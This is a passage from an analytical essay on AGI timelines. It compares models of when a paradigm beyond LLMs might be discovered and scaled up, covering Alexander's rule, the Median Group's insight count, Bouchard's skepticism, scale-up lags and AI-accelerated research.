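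Starting the record in the year of that success is harder to justify, because beginning the count with a success inflates the rate. A fairer count includes the years before. On Alexander's list, three advances since 1956 were arguably at least as big as the transformer: networks with several layers, deep learning and the transformer itself. Three in 70 years is a rate of 4.3% a year. At that rate, the chance of another is 12% within three years, about half of Alexander's figure, and it reaches 50% after sixteen years instead of nine.

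The longer record may overstate the wait, because it gives the 1970s, when few people worked on AI, as much weight as the 2020s. Alexander also considers the opposite possibility, that later discoveries take longer because the easy ones come first. He argues that fields usually add researchers over time, which keeps the interval between advances roughly constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. He therefore expects the next paradigm sooner than his rule predicts, and calls the rule "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

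### The Median Group's list of insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, took a more detailed approach by listing the insights behind current AI. According to *More Insight Timelines*, the list starts in Han Dynasty China. The model built on this list assumes that AI advances as insights accumulate, where an insight is an improvement in understanding that lets a system do more with the same resources.

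According to Epoch AI, the model gets from the list to a date by counting discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a network design for processing sequences that preceded the transformer, and fitting a straight line to their number since 1945. The user then estimates what share of the insights needed for AGI have already been found, and the model assumes that the rest will arrive at the same pace.

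Suppose researchers have found 100 insights and find another 1.5 a year. If AGI needs 200, finding the rest will take about 67 years.

| Share already found | Insights remaining | Years at 1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 267 |
| 50% | 100 | 67 |
| 80% | 25 | 17 |
| 95% | 5 | 4 |

Historians of AI can improve the count of 100 and the pace of 1.5, but nobody can look up the share. Hanson had the same difficulty when he asked specialists how far their subfields had come.

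A user who doesn't want to guess a single share can use a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that AGI needs more than *k* times as many insights as people have found is 1/*k*^α. The number α sets how optimistic the user is. If *a* is the time it would take to find all the known insights at the current pace, the chance of finding the rest within *t* years is

1 − (*a* / (*a* + *t*))^α

With α at 1, this is Alexander's rule again. But Epoch AI reports a much more pessimistic result, with a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and a median after the year 3000. Setting α to about 0.2 and counting 73 years from 1945 to 2018 gives similar figures. An α of 0.2 implies an 87% chance that people had found less than half of the insights, and a 63% chance that they had found less than a tenth. The distant median therefore comes almost entirely from the starting assumption about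 the share of insights already found, rather than from the list.

Epoch AI notes that the straight line could also be wrong in either direction. Progress would slow if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and it would speed up if more research money produces insights faster. The line partly supports Alexander, because the rate of discovery stayed roughly constant while the field grew enormously. But if all that growth was needed to keep the rate constant, the rate would fall once the field stopped growing.

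Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted them, giving 3% to the Median Group's model and 50% to Cotra's. They also gave 3% to a model with a very different date, which forecasts when it will be possible to scan a human brain and simulate it in detail, known as whole brain emulation. This requires good enough computing power, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and the model puts the chance of having all four at 25% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. The probabilities for each component are largely the modeller's own opinion, but Epoch AI suggests treating the model's date as a possible upper bound in case machine learning fails. Emulation would be a way to reach human-level intelligence without discovering a better learning algorithm, so the 88% is incompatible with the 15% from the Median Group's model.

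### More than one discovery

Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1% in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*. Bouchard expects that some paradigm beyond LLMs will eventually generalise better, but writes that "there's no telling how long it will take to be discovered". Bouchard thinks that even if someone found it soon, turning it into a working AGI within seven years would be extremely unlikely.

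Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, published a month later, describes several unsolved problems. AI can't learn from video as well as LLMs learn from text, it can't adapt quickly when circumstances change, and it needs far too much data. AlphaStar, for example, played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II against itself after copying human games. Bouchard generously assumes that a professional player has practiced for 23 years, which still means people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Some of the post has aged badly. Bouchard asked why LLMs had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific field, and eleven months later a Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. But AI's need for data remains a serious obstacle.

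Alexander's rule can be extended to several discoveries. If advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of at least *k* of them within *t* years is (*t* / (*a* + *t*))^*k*. For advances as big as LLMs, that gives:

| Advances needed | Chance within three years | Chance within ten years | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 53% | 9 years |
| 2 | 6% | 28% | 22 years |
| 3 | 2% | 15% | 35 years |

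Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on the missing piece being a single discovery. Needing three would delay the median by 26 years.

An advance can also be as big as the transformer without being the one AGI needs. LeCun would say this of the transformer. If only one in three such advances leads to AGI, each year counts for a third as much, and the formula becomes (*t*/3) / (*a* + *t*/3). The chance of finding the right advance within three years falls from 25% to 10%, and the median wait rises from 9 years to 27.

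These are good reasons to doubt that the rule gives an upper bound on the wait, but they don't justify a figure of 0.1%. Someone who has no idea when a discovery will come can't be nearly certain that it won't come next year. Alexander's rule would give a 0.1% chance within seven years only if the last comparable advance were about 7,000 years old. Bouchard's confidence must therefore come mainly from the time needed to develop the discovery once someone has made it.

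### From discovery to full size

The scale-up lag is the time between a method's discovery and its use at full scale. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and AlexNet demonstrated the method's capabilities 26 years later, in 2012. The transformer took five years, from 2017 to ChatGPT in 2022.

The start of the backpropagation lag is debatable. *ai milestones* dates Paul Werbos's proposal to apply the method to neural networks to 1982, which makes the lag 30 years. Bouchard has counted from 1970, which makes it about 41. *Timeline of machine learning* calls the 1980s work a rediscovery. The crucial idea for a replacement may likewise already exist in a paper that few people have read. If so, only the lag remains, and Alexander's rule for the next discovery doesn't apply.

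Computing power explains much of the difference between 26 years and five. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Over 26 years that is a factor of 38,000, so a training run that cost $1,000 in 2012 would have cost $38 million in 1986. LLM developers didn't have to wait for prices to fall that far, because companies were willing to spend much more. The largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years.

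Alexander responds to the argument about the lag by saying that "we've already scaled up". He argues that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

Byrnes made a similar argument in the comments on Bouchard's post. He wrote that in 2018 LLMs were little more than a paper or two, and the best AI couldn't pass a school science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, LLMs were solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that a new paradigm could develop even faster, because the data centres, experts and software already exist. Bouchard answered that seven years of LLMs had not produced AGI. Even people who expect AGI from LLMs mostly thought in 2025 that it would take another two to seven years, or nine to fourteen in total.

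That answer works well against anyone who expects LLMs to reach AGI, but Byrnes thinks they have a ceiling. On his view, their failure to reach AGI in seven years is weak evidence of how long a method without that ceiling would take. The example shows that a method can go from obscurity to worldwide use in seven years, but whether the next one would reach human level in that time depends on the method.

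Another commenter doubted that existing software would help much, because developers have tuned it for current methods. Byrnes conceded that some of it would be useless, but pointed out that researchers already use JAX, a programming tool built for machine learning, for calculations unrelated to deep learning. Tools for running software on many computers at once, built in the early 2010s for other purposes, also helped researchers develop deep learning.

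Bouchard is also concerned that most researchers might lack the computing power to test new ideas. A common estimate is that a brain performs about 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of each of the world's three fastest supercomputers. If an AGI needed that much, a big company could run one, but most researchers could not. The 10^18 estimate is a thousand times the 10^15 behind Cotra's lifetime anchor, and Byrnes thinks the true figure is lower than what today's LLMs use.

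Limited computing power was only one cause of the 26-year lag. Many researchers also abandoned neural networks in the 1990s because statistical methods did as well or better on a wider range of tasks. More computers won't shorten such a delay if nobody wants to run the new method on them. LeCun published his design in 2022, when he worked at Meta, which had plenty of computing power. Three years later, the main encoder of V-JEPA 2 had about a billion parameters, far fewer than a leading LLM. Alexander's condition that a company be "willing to bet on it" may be harder to meet than he suggests.

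The table combines the search time with the lag to show the chance that a replacement is in use at full scale within ten years, assuming one advance is enough.

| Scale-up lag | Advance as big as LLMs | Advance as big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| 2 years | 47% | 33% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 7 years | 25% | 16% |

These are possible values of *r*, the chance that a replacement arrives in time if existing methods fail. A five-year lag reduces the chance by about a third. If only one advance in three leads to AGI, the figures for a five-year lag fall to 16% and 9%. A 26-year lag would reduce every figure to zero, but it is hard to see what would cause one now, unless the new method needed far more computing power than LLMs or researchers ignored it for decades.

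### When companies would start looking

Alexander also argues that the search may not cause a delay. He writes that in the past, when an old paradigm stopped turning extra computing power into better results, a new one allowed scaling to continue. As long as LLMs keep improving, companies have no reason to risk anything else. If they stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress to resume where it left off. Yudkowsky similarly argued against Cotra that people look for new methods when the old ones are slow.

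If companies are hardly looking now, the nine years since the transformer are weak evidence that a replacement is hard to find, which is a reason to expect a quick discovery once they start. But "a few months" is plausible only if one of the proposals is nearly ready. Sutton's OaK still lacks reliable continual learning, and V-JEPA 2 needs people to supply its intermediate goals. A company that switched to either now would need years of research to match the LLMs it was replacing.

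Genewein and colleagues also expect a paradigm shift when current methods reach a ceiling. They distinguish shifts from "evolutions" such as continual learning and much longer working memory, and they think AGI will need some of these evolutions. Their examples of possible shifts include explicit world models and pretraining by reinforcement learning, so LeCun and Sutton would both be proposing one. They consider it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects.

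That fairly describes forecasts that name a particular method and year. Alexander's rule is compatible with it, since an 80% range of one to 81 years reflects very little knowledge. But even a forecaster who knows that little can't justify a value of *r* close to zero.

### AI as the discoverer

All of these estimates would be too late if AI found the replacement itself. Genewein and colleagues say that neural networks may not be enough for further progress, but that even AI short of human level could speed up the research needed to get past this obstacle. They cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best. Both found new algorithms or mathematical constructions.

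If AI makes the search *g* times faster, *t* years of searching count as *gt* years, and the chance of success becomes *gt* / (*a* + *gt*). Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster by October 2026. If the same factor applied to the search for an advance as big as LLMs, the chance of finding one within ten years would rise from 53% to 65%. For an advance as big as deep learning, it would rise from 38% to 52%.

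Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether such speed-ups will last. The speed-ups could fade fairly quickly if developers can't produce good enough tests of new systems fast enough, or if maintaining the faster pace takes rapidly growing resources.

Anthropic's speed-up also doesn't directly measure how much AI would speed up the search for a replacement, because it concerns work that mostly improves existing methods. AI that looks for small improvements can be scored on each attempt, but a new paradigm might score badly for years. Javed expects any new kind of algorithm to do worse than LLMs at first. Backpropagation did worse than statistical methods throughout the 1990s, so an AI system that kept only the best-scoring ideas would have discarded it.

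Genewein and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. The 3-SAT result shows that a model can contradict experts, but it came with a proof, so nobody had to judge whether the idea was promising. Bouchard is more pessimistic and thinks that research is one of the most changeable jobs and that no AI can do it until it can adapt from small amounts of data. If so, AI would need to overcome its main weakness before it could help to fix it. This conclusion goes too far, because AI can write the code and run the tests while people judge which ideas are promising.

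How much this division of labour helps depends on what an experiment costs, because even a very fast researcher has to wait for the results. At 2025 prices, $100 million would pay for about 500 training runs the size of a human lifetime, but only about eight the size of GPT-4. If Byrnes is right that the new algorithm needs little computing power, AI could test hundreds of versions at once. If a new method only shows its advantage at the scale of today's LLMs, the tests would compete for chips with the models companies already sell.
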